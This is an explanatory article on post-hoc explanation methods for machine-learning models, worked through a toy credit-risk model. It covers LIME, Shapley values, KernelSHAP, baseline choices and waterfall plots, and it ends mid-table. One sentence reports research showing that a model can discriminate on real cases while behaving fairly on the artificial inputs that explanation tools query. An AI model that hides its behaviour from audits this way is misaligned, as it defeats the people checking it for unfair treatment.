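# Post-hoc explanation of deployed models, and the reduction and visualisation techniques behind it

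## What post-hoc explanations are and why they simplify

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's behaviour that someone produces after training, without changing the model. During training, a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit example data. People then use the model to score loan applicants, label medical scans or continue sentences. Its outputs come without reasons, but the people who build it, rely on it or are affected by its decisions often want to know why it gave a particular output or how it behaves in general. Post-hoc methods supply something a person can understand, such as a bar chart of the factors behind a credit score, a photograph with some regions coloured, or a scatter plot in which similar items lie close together. All of these show far less than the model computes.

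The alternative to post-hoc explanation is a transparent model, one simple enough to understand directly, such as a short list of rules. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, prefer transparent models wherever they are feasible, but add that large language models and many other modern systems have no known transparent design, which often leaves post-hoc methods as the only option. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, give a more mundane reason for using post-hoc methods, which they think people rarely discuss. Companies tend to adopt an off-the-shelf, general-purpose model and think about explaining it later, and they usually lack the staff to build a competitive transparent one.

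*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019), a survey of about 400 publications, sets out three levels of transparency. Simulatability, the strictest, requires that a person can think through the model as a whole. Decomposability requires that every input, parameter and calculation makes sense by itself. Algorithmic transparency, the weakest, requires only that mathematical analysis can show how the model gets from input to output. A model made of if-then rules stops being simulatable if it grows from five rules to five thousand, even though each rule is still as readable as before.

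The border with post-hoc explanation is also blurry. The chapter *Methods Overview* in Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning gives the example of linear regression, which predicts by adding up weighted features (input variables, such as income, a word or a pixel). Multiplying each feature's value by its weight and subtracting the average effect gives Shapley values, which are normally classed as a post-hoc method.

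People hope transparent models will provide faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model does. A short rule list is faithful because it is its own explanation, whereas a post-hoc explanation is separate from the model and can be wrong. Madsen and colleagues criticise both approaches. They argue that post-hoc research alternates between proposing methods and debunking them, and that many supposedly transparent designs are only partly transparent. They give the example of attention weights, which form a readable weighted sum inside some language-processing networks. The items in that sum are intermediate results that an opaque network has already mixed together, so a high weight on the fifth position need not mean that the fifth word mattered.

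### The example credit model

A toy case makes these definitions concrete. A lender estimates the risk that an applicant will fail to repay from two features: A, which is 1 if the applicant has missed a payment and 0 otherwise, and B, which is 1 if the applicant has high debt and 0 otherwise. The formula is

Risk = 0.10 + 0.20A + 0.10B + 0.30AB

and the lender refuses anyone whose risk exceeds 0.25. In the population 20% have missed a payment and 50% have high debt, independently of each other, which gives four kinds of applicant.

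| Missed payment (A) | High debt (B) | Share of population | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40% | 0.10 | accept |
| 0 | 1 | 40% | 0.20 | accept |
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 0.30 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 0.70 | refuse |

The average risk is 0.22. The applicant whose case needs explaining has both problems and scores 0.70.

This model is simple enough to understand without a post-hoc method, so one can check any explanation of it against how it actually works. Even so, it is hard to explain for two reasons. The decision depends only on the missed payment, whereas the score depends on both features. Also, 0.30 of the applicant's 0.70 score arises only because the two problems occur together, and the formula doesn't determine which of them that 0.30 should be attributed to.

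### Local or global, from outside or from inside

A local explanation concerns one output for one input, such as this applicant's predicted risk of 0.70. A global explanation describes how a model behaves across many inputs. The two can differ and both be correct. For example, high debt adds 0.10 to the risk of an applicant with a clean record and 0.40 to the risk of one who has missed a payment. The average effect over the population is 0.16, which doesn't match the effect for any individual applicant.

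Averaging local explanations can give a global one for tables of data, because a column such as debt means the same thing in every row. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a company that tried to average heatmaps, images that colour each part of an input by how much it contributed, across 100 million video frames of drivers' faces. The attempt failed because the same pixel can show a mouth in one frame and a headrest in the next.

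Methods also differ in the access they need, and some only need to query the model. Molnar describes their common procedure: sample some data, alter it, collect the model's predictions for the altered data and aggregate the results. Altering usually means treating a feature as absent, which requires a baseline, the value or data that stands in for the missing feature. Because these methods don't need access to the model's internals, they work on a model behind a vendor's interface and keep working when the vendor swaps one model for another. The drawback is the number of queries they can require. Four queries are enough to describe the example credit model completely, but thirty yes-or-no features have over a billion combinations, so in practice the method has to sample them.

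Other methods use the model's internals. These may be its gradients, which give the rate at which the output changes as each input changes, or its activation vectors, the lists of numbers that a layer of a neural network computes for one input. Gradients take little computation to obtain from a neural network, but they do not exist for every model. Madsen and colleagues note that even "post-hoc" methods have requirements of this sort. Depending on the method, these may include a differentiable model, the training data, or an input made of words or word fragments.

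### The six kinds in the 2019 survey

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues sorted post-hoc explanations into six kinds, which the table applies to the refused applicant.

| Kind | What the reader gets | For the refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Generated sentences or symbols that describe the model's reasoning | "Refused because of a missed payment" |
| Visual | A picture of the model's behaviour | A chart of the four risk levels |
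| Local | An account of one part of the range of inputs | How risk varies among people who have missed a payment |
| By example | Cases related to the output | A past customer with the same two problems |
| By simplification | A new, simpler model that imitates the first | "Refuse whoever has missed a payment" |
| Feature relevance | A score for each feature | One number for the missed payment, one for the debt |

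Later writers mostly call feature relevance "feature attribution" and the simplified model a "surrogate model". A surrogate may approximate the original model for all inputs or only for those near a particular input.

The kinds on the list overlap. "Visual" and "text" describe format, "local" describes scope, and the rest describe content, so a single method can belong to four kinds at once. LIME, for instance, fits a small linear model around one input, takes feature scores from that model and draws them as bars. The list also has no separate place for the counterfactual explanation, which gives a small change to the input that would have changed the decision ("without the missed payment, your risk would be 0.20 and you would have the loan").

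The survey's entry on visual explanations notes that many visualisation methods are used together with dimensionality reduction, which is any technique that replaces many numbers per item with a few while keeping some chosen structure. A page has two dimensions and an activation vector may have thousands, so anyone who wants to plot activation vectors as points has to reduce them first. In the resulting scatter plot, points that are close together are supposed to represent data that are alike in some way.

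### The argument from human limits

Post-hoc explanations simplify mainly because a model's full computation is too large to show. A single prediction by a neural network can take millions of multiplications, and Molnar sees no chance that a person could follow the exact path from input to output.

Human working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, is tiny by comparison. A 2025 review, *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, gives its capacity as four chunks, plus or minus one, revised from the older estimate of seven plus or minus two, though this figure is not settled. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity*, also from 2025, describes a long dispute over whether memory has a fixed number of slots or can hold any number of items, with each one making the others less precise. Under either theory, a reader facing a chart with forty bars would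 lose most of them or remember them all imprecisely.

People also leave out most causes when they explain things to each other. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and found that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They choose one or two causes, with certain biases, and treat those as the explanation. They also ask contrastive questions about why one thing happened instead of another. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2018) accordingly argues that a feature's relevance depends on the recipient's interests and expectations as well as on its statistical weight.

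The right explanation for the refused applicant depends on the comparison being made. If the applicant asks why the lender refused instead of accepting, the answer should be the missed payment, because without it the risk would have been 0.20. If the applicant asks why the risk is 0.70 when another person with a missed payment got 0.30, the answer should be the debt. Both answers are true, and each cites a single cause. A method that ranks features by size and prints the top one doesn't account for which question the applicant has in mind.

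All this supports keeping explanations short, but less broadly than it may seem. Memory limits how much readers can hold in mind, but they can look at a chart again. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, favour selecting causes when there are more than a handful, but accept that a visualisation might show many at once. The chapter *Human-friendly Explanations*, from an older edition of Molnar's book, recommends giving one to three reasons to lay readers and people in a hurry. It excludes from this advice anyone who is debugging a model or is legally required to list every factor, because a selection leaves out part of the truth. Whether short explanations help readers has to be tested by experiment.

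### Four ways to reduce, and what each loses

One can keep **fewer features** by dropping those with low scores or by pooling scores. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) describes pooling for images. One can add the scores of a pixel's red, green and blue components to get one score per pixel, or add up the scores across whole regions. One group used regions to compare the total for the object in a photograph with the total for everything around it. Dropping or merging features loses their separate contributions, along with any effect that depended on a combination of them. A reader who learns only that the applicant missed a payment can do no better than guess a risk of 0.50, which is the average for such people even though no applicant has that risk.

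Keeping **fewer cases** means showing a handful of typical or similar examples instead of the whole dataset, which leaves out the unusual ones. In the example credit model, the two most common kinds of applicant make up 80% of the population and both get their loans, so an explanation built on those two would contain no refusals.

Keeping **fewer directions** means describing each item by its position along a few directions, each a weighted combination of the original numbers. Suppose an analyst replaces A and B with their sum, a count of problems. Someone with only a missed payment and someone with only high debt both score 1, although the lender refuses one and accepts the other. The method discards any difference that does not lie along the chosen directions. This loss is easy to spot with two features, but generally not with a thousand features and axes that have no everyday name.

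Finally, an explanation can keep every feature and every case but substitute a **simpler function**. For the example credit model, the additive formula with the best least-squares fit over the population is 0.07 + 0.35A + 0.16B. It reproduces all four decisions and accounts for 88% of the variation in risk, but it gives the refused applicant a risk of 0.58 where the model gives 0.70, and it leaves out how the two problems make each other worse. Montavon and colleagues point to the same gap in explanations that approximate a neural network by the first-order terms of a Taylor expansion, which treat the function as a sum of straight-line effects. Such explanations are partial because the higher-order terms they omit are typically not zero.

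### Who uses explanations

In 2020, Bhatt and colleagues found that the main readers of explanations were the engineers who had built the model and wanted to debug it, rather than the people affected by its decisions. Domain experts such as loan officers were the next most common readers. The researchers interviewed roughly fifty people from roughly thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and around thirty spoke about how their organisations had used them. Feature attribution was by far the most common technique. None of the interviewees reported deploying a global method.

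Debugging often meant looking for shortcuts, cues that predict the answer in the training data but have no bearing on the task. At the company that filmed drivers, a detector for raised cheeks attended to the mouth, because smiling raises the cheeks. An engineer can act on such a finding, but organisations were more reluctant to show explanations to customers, partly because the explanations often differed from what domain experts believed.

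These findings fit poorly with the argument that human limits justify giving only a few causes. That argument is strongest for lay readers, but the people who read explanations in 2020 were mainly those for whom *Human-friendly Explanations* recommends a complete list.

The interviews are now old, and later studies cover different groups, so together they don't show a clear trend. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 experts in language processing from industry and universities between December 2023 and September 2024. All of them used methods that alter the input and measure how the output changes, chiefly LIME and SHAP, a family of approximations to Shapley values. Four found their methods sufficient for their goals and eleven did not. Some had no agreed way of judging whether an explanation was good, and some found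 their usual methods infeasible on large language models.

Moshkovitz and colleagues got a more positive answer from 34 researchers and practitioners: 15 said that explanation methods had helped significantly and another 11 said moderately. But a method can help and still fall short, so their question was easier to answer positively, and people who had found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond. More worryingly, 15 of the 34 did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 8 had either assumed faithfulness or not evaluated it. In choosing a method, 18 were guided by ease of implementation and only 10 by rigorous research. Feature attribution was again the most popular approach, with 24 people using 16 different techniques. Yet when the same team used a language model to help count the papers on explanation at three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023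 and 2024, only 18% of the 617 papers were about feature attribution.

Convenience also influences which explanations developers make. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants had to explain an image classifier. Of their solutions for individual predictions, 98% marked pixels or drew boxes on the image, generally using library software. Participants often wrote nothing about how to read the result.

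Some organisations that use models every day hardly explain them. For *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) held 15 interviews at nine news organisations, seven of which personalise what readers see. The organisations rarely prioritised explanation over daily operational work, although a few teams had built visual tools that helped engineers and newsrooms talk to each other.

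### What deployment adds

A deployed model has to answer quickly, but explaining a prediction may take much longer than making it. An insurer interviewed by Bhatt and colleagues wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums. The calculation took too long to run for each customer, and when the engineers let it finish anyway, it kept returning the same few outliers.

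The data also change over time. If the share of people with high debt in the example population rose from 50% to 80%, the average risk would rise from 0.22 to about 0.27. An unchanged model would still give the refused applicant a score of 0.70, but in an explanation that uses the average as its baseline, the difference to be explained would fall from 0.48 to 0.43. Someone comparing this year's chart with last year's could easily conclude that the model had changed. One organisation told the interviewers that it could already measure how far each feature had drifted, and wanted to compare that with which features the model relied on most.

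Sometimes the model itself changes, as when a lender retrains it or a vendor updates it. An explanation computed for one version may not hold for the next, even if the two versions agree on nearly every decision. Anyone who may have to defend a decision later therefore needs to store the model version and the baseline along with the explanation. Comparing models can also be useful in itself. One content-moderation team measured how much it had to alter an image before a detector missed it, and used the average to rank candidate models and successive versions.

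Three of the organisations also raised privacy concerns. An explanation reveals information about the model, and sometimes about the people in its training data. Anyone who sees the scores of all four kinds of applicant can solve for every coefficient in the example credit model, and for a purely additive model a single gradient reveals all the weights. An explanation by example may show a real customer's record to a stranger. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues observe that withholding explanations does not guarantee privacy either, because a model that nobody understands may have stored private data without anyone noticing.

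## Dividing one prediction among its inputs: LIME and Shapley values

In practice, most feature attribution uses LIME or an approximation to Shapley values. Both switch off parts of the input, collect the model's outputs and turn them into one score per part. In the example credit model, each method has to assign the 0.30 that the two problems produce together, and they don't always assign it the same way.

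### Fitting a linear model near one input

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", as a way to explain any classifier. LIME first recodes the input as a list of parts, each either present or absent. The parts are words for a text and super-pixels for a photograph, which are patches of adjoining pixels with similar colours. The model may use a different representation, such as a long vector of numbers for each word, but readers need parts they can recognise.

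The software then makes variants of the input by removing random selections of parts, which means deleting words or painting patches grey, and gets the model's output for each variant. Variants close to the original count for more. Ribeiro and colleagues use the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the variant's distance from the original and σ, the kernel width, sets how fast the weight falls. The last step is to fit a linear model g to the outputs f by minimising

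Σ weight(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

over all variants z, while allowing g at most K parts with non-zero coefficients. To choose the K parts they use Lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then they refit those K by least squares. The coefficients are the explanation.

The chapter *LIME* in Molnar's textbook uses a spam filter for YouTube comments as an example. It weights each altered version of the comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" by the share of the original's seven pieces that remain.

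| What remains of the comment | Spam probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| For Song visit my channel! ;) | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| For visit my channel! ;) | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Christmas Song visit my ;) | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| For Song visit ;) | 0.17 | 0.57 |

The probability is high whenever "channel!" is present and low whenever it is absent, so the linear model gives "channel!" a large positive coefficient and gives the other words listed in the chapter coefficients of zero. For a harmless comment, "PSY is a good guy", every listed coefficient is zero because no deletion changes the predicted class. A reader who saw this second chart without the variants used to produce it might well think the software had failed.

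Explanations of this kind can expose shortcuts. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of unseen posts correctly. LIME showed that for one post the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Test accuracy did not reveal the problem because the test posts had the same headers.

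### Choices that change a LIME explanation

The analyst chooses how to divide the input into parts, and this choice limits what the explanation can show. Greying out a single pixel hardly changes the output of an image classifier, so very small parts all get scores near zero. Very large parts can combine things the reader may want to separate, such as a dog and its lead, and a single score can't show which of them mattered. Some behaviour can't be explained by any division into patches. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", where the tone is spread across the whole image.

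Kernel width also matters, as the example credit model shows. The model has only four possible inputs, so LIME can query them all instead of sampling. Let "absent" mean 0, and let D² be the number of problems removed from the refused applicant's record.

| Kernel width σ | Score for missed payment | Score for high debt | Fitted risk for the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very wide (all four inputs count equally) | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
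| 1 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.70 |

With equal weights, the fitted line is 0.025 + 0.35A + 0.25B, which misses all four true risks by 0.075. Narrowing the kernel improves the fit at the applicant's own record but inflates both scores. Removing either problem also removes the whole 0.30 interaction, so a narrow kernel counts nearly all of it twice. The two scores then add up to almost 0.90, although the applicant's risk is only 0.60 above that of someone with a clean record. A wide kernel gives the average effect of each problem across the four kinds of applicant, while a narrow kernel gives the effect of changing a single thing on this applicant's record, and a chart of the scores doesn't show which kernel was used.

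The ranking stays the same in this case, but Molnar gives an example with one feature where the fitted effect is positive, negative or zero depending on the width. For tabular data, the Python software sets the width to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. Molnar knows of no good justification for the 0.75 and can only advise trying several widths to see whether the explanations make sense.

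A smaller number of terms, K, makes the explanation shorter but less complete. With K = 1 and a kernel width of 1, the applicant's explanation keeps only the missed payment and gives a risk of 0.59 instead of 0.70. The software can report how closely the linear model matches the sampled outputs, so the analyst can see this kind of error and has good reason to withhold the chart when the match is poor.

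Random sampling adds noise, and Molnar found that repeating the sampling can change the explanation. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) also argues that fitting a LIME explanation involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Drawing more samples reduces the sampling noise but takes longer. In 2016, explaining a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees with 5,000 samples took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one from a large image network took about ten minutes.

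### The Shapley value

LIME's weights are a matter of judgement, whereas Shapley values are the only division of the credit that meets a particular set of conditions. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in a 1953 paper on cooperative games, in which players earn a joint payoff and have to share it. When Shapley values are used to explain a prediction, the features are the players, and the payoff v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are present.

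A feature's Shapley value is the average change it causes in the prediction when features are added one at a time, taken over all possible orders. With 0 as the baseline for both features, the example credit model starts at 0.10. If the missed payment is added first, it raises the prediction by 0.20, and the debt then raises it by 0.40. If the debt is added first, it raises the prediction by 0.10, and the missed payment then raises it by 0.50. The Shapley values are therefore (0.20 + 0.50)/2 = 0.35 for the missed payment and (0.40 + 0.10)/2 = 0.25 for the debt.

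For d features, the value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i in a random order.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, list the four conditions, or axioms, that single out this formula.

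- Efficiency: the values add up to the difference between the full output and the starting value.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every set get the same value.
- Dummy: a feature that makes no difference to any set gets zero.
- Linearity: if a payoff is a weighted sum of simpler payoffs, its values are the same weighted sum of the simpler values.

The example illustrates the proof that no other formula satisfies the axioms. Any payoff is a weighted sum of all-or-nothing games, each with a payoff of 1 if every member of some group is present and 0 otherwise. The refused applicant's extra risk is 0.20 times the game for the missed payment alone, plus 0.10 times the game for debt alone, plus 0.30 times the game for the pair. By the dummy axiom, the first two amounts go entirely to the feature concerned. In the game for the pair, neither feature has any effect alone,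 so symmetry and efficiency require an even split of 0.15 each. By linearity, the totals are 0.35 for the missed payment and 0.25 for debt.

The axioms determine how the 0.30 is divided, but the chart no longer shows that there was an interaction. A different lender might use the formula 0.10 + 0.35A + 0.25B, which has no interaction, and this applicant would get the same risk of 0.70 and the same two bars. Without the missed payment, that lender would calculate a risk of 0.35 and still refuse, whereas the example model would give a risk of 0.20, low enough to accept. An applicant therefore can't learn from the Shapley values whether clearing up the missed payment would help.

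Some extensions keep interactions visible. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of 105 works, describes the Shapley–Taylor index, which scores groups of features as well as single ones. For the applicant it returns 0.20, 0.10 and 0.30, exactly the terms of the formula. But the extra scores need extra bars, and a model with 14 features has 91 pairs, far too many for the short explanations that lay readers can take in.

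*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, brought LIME and Shapley values into one framework. Both describe a prediction as a starting value plus one number for each part that is present. Lundberg and Lee proved that, within this form, only Shapley values satisfy three properties: the starting value and the numbers add up to the prediction, absent parts get zero, and a part's number does not fall if the model changes so that the part contributes at least as much as before in every combination. The third property is called consistency. LIME with its usual weights can break the first property, as it did above by predicting 0.625, and it can also break consistency.

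Shapley values satisfy more axioms than LIME, but whether that matters to an analyst depends on the question. Aas and colleagues point out that the two methods make different comparisons. Shapley values explain the gap between a driver's predicted chance of a crash and the average for all drivers, while LIME explains the gap between that driver and similar drivers. An insurer's customer may be asking about the second gap.

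### From exponential cost to milliseconds

An exact calculation needs the model's output for every subset of features, and d features have 2^d subsets. There are 16,384 subsets for 14 features and over a quadrillion for 50, which *Interpreting Parton Distributions with Shapley Values* (2026) calls a typical number of features. Each subset may also take many queries, because the method has to average over the possible values of the absent features. The simplest remedy is to draw random orders of arrival and average each feature's contribution over them. The estimate is right on average, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders drawn.

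KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, usually needs fewer queries for the same accuracy. It is LIME's regression with different weights. For a subset of k features out of d, the weight is

(d − 1) / [ C(d, k) × k × (d − k) ]

where C(d, k) is the number of subsets of size k. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) makes the same connection, deriving KernelSHAP as one case of fitting a simple function to a model around an input. With ten features, a subset of one feature or of nine weighs 70 times as much as a subset of five. LIME gives little weight to a variant with nearly everything removed, whereas KernelSHAP values it highly because it shows what a feature does almost alone. For the empty and full sets the formula gives infinite weight, which forces the fitted line through both.

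In the example credit model, the line must therefore equal 0.10 for a clean record and 0.70 for the refused applicant. The best line under those constraints has slopes of 0.35 and 0.25, which are the Shapley values. An equally weighted fit has the same slopes, but only because there are two features. Matching both ends makes the KernelSHAP line wrong in between. It gives 0.45 for someone with only a missed payment, whose real risk is 0.30, and 0.35 for someone with only high debt, whose real risk is 0.20.

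TreeSHAP avoids sampling subsets when the model is a collection of decision trees, a very common design for tables of data. It follows all subsets down a tree at once, tracking what proportion of them reaches each branch. Sarpong and Commey give its running time as proportional to T × L × D², for T trees, each with L leaves and depth D. For 500 trees with 32 leaves and a depth of 5, that is about 400,000 steps, and adding another column to the data does not double the number of steps.

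A payment system that must approve or block a card within milliseconds may not have time for even a few hundred queries. The alternative is to train a second model in advance to output an input's Shapley values in a single pass. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) built such approximators for eight variants of the Shapley value, which they then compared in a study with fraud analysts. They trained each one to minimise KernelSHAP's regression error, averaged over many inputs, and forced its outputs to add up to the right total.

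With zero as the baseline, the approximator picked the same top feature as a long KernelSHAP run about 90% of the time. That may be good enough for sorting cases into queues, but naming the wrong feature about one time in ten would be hard to defend in letters telling customers the main reason for a refusal. The mistakes would also be hard to notice, because the approximator's scores add up to the correct total even when it has divided that total wrongly among the features.

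### What stands in for an absent feature

The formula for Shapley values does not specify a baseline, and the choice of baseline can matter more than the algorithm. Here are four defensible explanations of the refused applicant's 0.70.

| What replaces an absent feature | Starting value | Missed payment | High debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed clean record | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| A fixed record with high debt only | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
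| Values drawn from the whole population | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Values drawn from accepted applicants | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.125 |

The calculation for the population row starts from the average risk with nothing known, which is 0.22. Knowing only about the missed payment raises the average to 0.50, knowing only about the debt raises it to 0.30, and knowing both raises it to 0.70. The missed payment therefore gets half of (0.50 − 0.22) plus half of (0.70 − 0.30), which is 0.34, and the debt gets the remaining 0.14. High debt gets a smaller share here than when the baseline is a clean record, because half the population has high debt.

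A fixed baseline takes little computation and is easy to describe, but someone has to choose its values. Zero makes sense for "number of missed payments" but is odd for "age". Drawing from the data avoids choosing a single reference person, but the explanation then depends on who is in the data. Accepted applicants are arguably the best comparison for someone who asks why the lender refused them. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues list other options, including uniform draws from each feature's range, which ignore how common the values are.

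When features are related, one must also decide whether the replacement values should fit the values that stay. A marginal baseline draws the absent features from the data regardless of the present features. A conditional baseline draws them only from cases that match the present features. The two baselines give the same result in the example credit model because its two features are independent. Suppose instead that everyone who has missed a payment also has high debt, while 20% of people still have a missed payment and 50% have high debt. The average risk becomes 0.25.

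With the marginal baseline, the missed payment gets 0.325 and the debt 0.125. Half of the replacement values pair a missed payment with low debt, a combination no one in this population has. The conditional baseline never produces that pairing. Everyone with a missed payment has high debt, so knowing about the missed payment alone raises the average risk to 0.70. The missed payment then gets 0.375 and the debt 0.075. Both pairs of values add up to 0.45.

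### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional baseline but approximated that baseline with the marginal one, because the marginal baseline is much easier to compute. Researchers soon disagreed about whether this approximation was a flaw or an improvement.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the marginal baseline, which had been treated as an approximation, was the right choice, and that the definition was wrong to use the conditional one. In their example, a model outputs its first input and ignores its second, but in the data the two inputs are always equal, and both are 0 half the time and 1 the other half. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above average. The marginal baseline attributes all of that to the first input, while the conditional baseline attributes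 0.25 to each, because learning the second input reveals the first. The conditional result doesn't strictly breach the dummy axiom, since the axiom concerns the payoffs v(S), which do depend on the second input under that baseline. But it still credits an input the model ignores, when the user wanted to know about the model.

Their general causal argument is that a program's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations in the outside world, so one should measure an input's influence by setting it by hand and leaving the others unchanged. This breaks the input's link with the others, as the marginal baseline does.

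Aas and colleagues disagreed, warning that assuming independence could give very wrong explanations, even for a simple linear model. The dispute is partly about definitions, because they measured error against the conditional values, which they took to be the true ones. For a linear model, the marginal values come straight from the coefficients and describe the formula exactly.

Their concern applies more strongly to flexible models. Nothing in training makes such a model behave sensibly on combinations of inputs that never occur, such as a large flat with no rooms, and a marginal baseline queries it on many of them. *Interpreting Parton Distributions with Shapley Values* reports that this distorts results in particle physics, where the inputs are typically strongly correlated. Explanations that rely on unrealistic queries can also be manipulated. Sarpong and Commey recount work by Slack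 and colleagues, who showed that a model can discriminate on real cases but not on the artificial ones that LIME and KernelSHAP generate, so that its explanations don't reveal the discrimination.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, proposed that the choice between marginal and conditional values should depend on the purpose, and ran an experiment to support each. For loans, they trained a logistic regression on data from the lender LendingClub, then set up to ten of each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average. The predicted risk fell far more when the ranking came from marginal values than when it came from conditional ones. This test favours marginal values, because in a linear model a feature's marginal value equals the change caused by setting that feature to its average. But it does show that conditional values can direct applicants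 towards features that they could change without affecting the prediction.

In a biology example, Chen and colleagues took real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They first used a Lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did, because they shared credit within each group. The researchers then tried Elastic Net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes and that biologists already favoured. With that model, marginal values also reflected the correlations. This suggests that a researcher who wants to learn about the world may do better to change the model than the baseline.

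Conditional values can also help find stand-ins for a feature that a model is not supposed to use. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict five-year mortality without body mass index. The index still had a nonzero conditional value because it correlated with waist circumference and the other inputs. A lender could similarly check whether a model that isn't given ethnicity effectively relies on it through postcodes. That result is poorly suited to a chart for the applicant, because the chart would list a factor that the model never received.

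Researchers still disagree about whether to use marginal or conditional Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey (2026) relayed a recommendation to report marginal values by default for tabular data, and to discuss conditional values when the correlation is built into the columns. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) described the conditional version as standard and left out the marginal one. The case for marginal values is stronger when explaining a deployed model's decision to the person it affects, provided that the analyst checks how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs.

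The conditional baseline is also harder to compute, because it needs a separate estimate for every subset of features. A model with eight features has 254 subsets, not counting the empty and full sets. One approach is to assume a shape for the data, such as a bell curve in several dimensions, and draw matching values from it. In Olsen and Christensen's simulations, this worked best when the data had that shape and notably worse when they did not. Another is to train a regression on each subset that predicts the model's output from the present features alone. Olsen and Christensen did this with TabPFN, a network trained beforehand on over 100 million artificial datasets that can handle a new table without retraining. It was the most accurate method in most cases and only slightly behind in the rest, at a fraction of the runtime of the best alternative.

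An analyst can also leave the credit for related features undivided. Aas and colleagues suggest adding up the Shapley values of features that depend on each other and reporting one number for the group, such as +0.20 for income and debt-to-income ratio together. This is less specific than a separate value for each feature, but it avoids arguments about a split determined by the baseline.

### Reading a waterfall plot

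A waterfall plot, described in Lin and Fukuyama's *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026), is the usual way to draw the Shapley values of one prediction. The plot starts at the average prediction. Each feature has a bar that begins where the last one ended and runs right if its Shapley value is positive or left if it is negative. The software orders the bars by size, and the final bar ends at the prediction being explained. For the refused applicant, with the population as baseline, the bar for the missed payment runs from 0.22 to 0.56 and the bar for the high debt runs from 0.56 to 0.70.

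Only the values at the two ends are model outputs or averages of model outputs. The 0.56 in the middle is neither the risk of any applicant nor the average risk of people who have missed a payment, which is 0.50. The order of the bars doesn't show how the model works, because the model doesn't compute anything in that order.

A more serious mistake is to compare the bars with the cut-off for a decision. The lender refuses anyone with a risk above 0.25. An applicant with high debt but no missed payment has a risk of 0.20 and gets the loan, but adding the debt's bar of 0.14 to the starting value of 0.22 gives 0.36, which wrongly suggests a refusal. The debt's bar includes half of its joint effect with the missed payment, and that half disappears if no payment was missed.

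Explanations of many classifiers use log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. On this scale, bars of equal length do not mean equal changes in probability. Going from 0 to −1 takes the probability from 50% to 27%, while going from −5 to −6 takes it from 0.7% to 0.2%. Lin and Fukuyama show a plot for a model that predicts whether a person earns over $50,000 a year. The bars end at −6.75, a probability of about 0.1%, and the longest bar is for the person's lack of capital gains.

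When a model has more than two classes, each feature gets one value per class, and a single row of bars can't show them all. Lin and Fukuyama replace the bars with a path through a space that has one dimension per class, then reduce it to two dimensions for the page, so the reader also has to allow for the information lost in that reduction.

### What an analyst should record

The same applicant has now received several different pairs of scores, all calculated correctly. Sarpong and Commey conclude from such differences that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they classify methods by the choices that produce the scores. For LIME and Shapley values, these choices are what it means for an input to be absent, which baseline to compare against and how to sample variants. Methods based on a network's gradients or layers also require a choice of path from the baseline to the input,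 or of a rule for passing scores back through the network. Sarpong and Commey hold that a disagreement between two methods reveals something about the model only if both methods make the same choices.

They turn this into a ten-item checklist, which they offer as a proposal, not an agreed standard. The table shows the checklist completed for the waterfall plot above.

| Item | What to record | Entry for the refused applicant |
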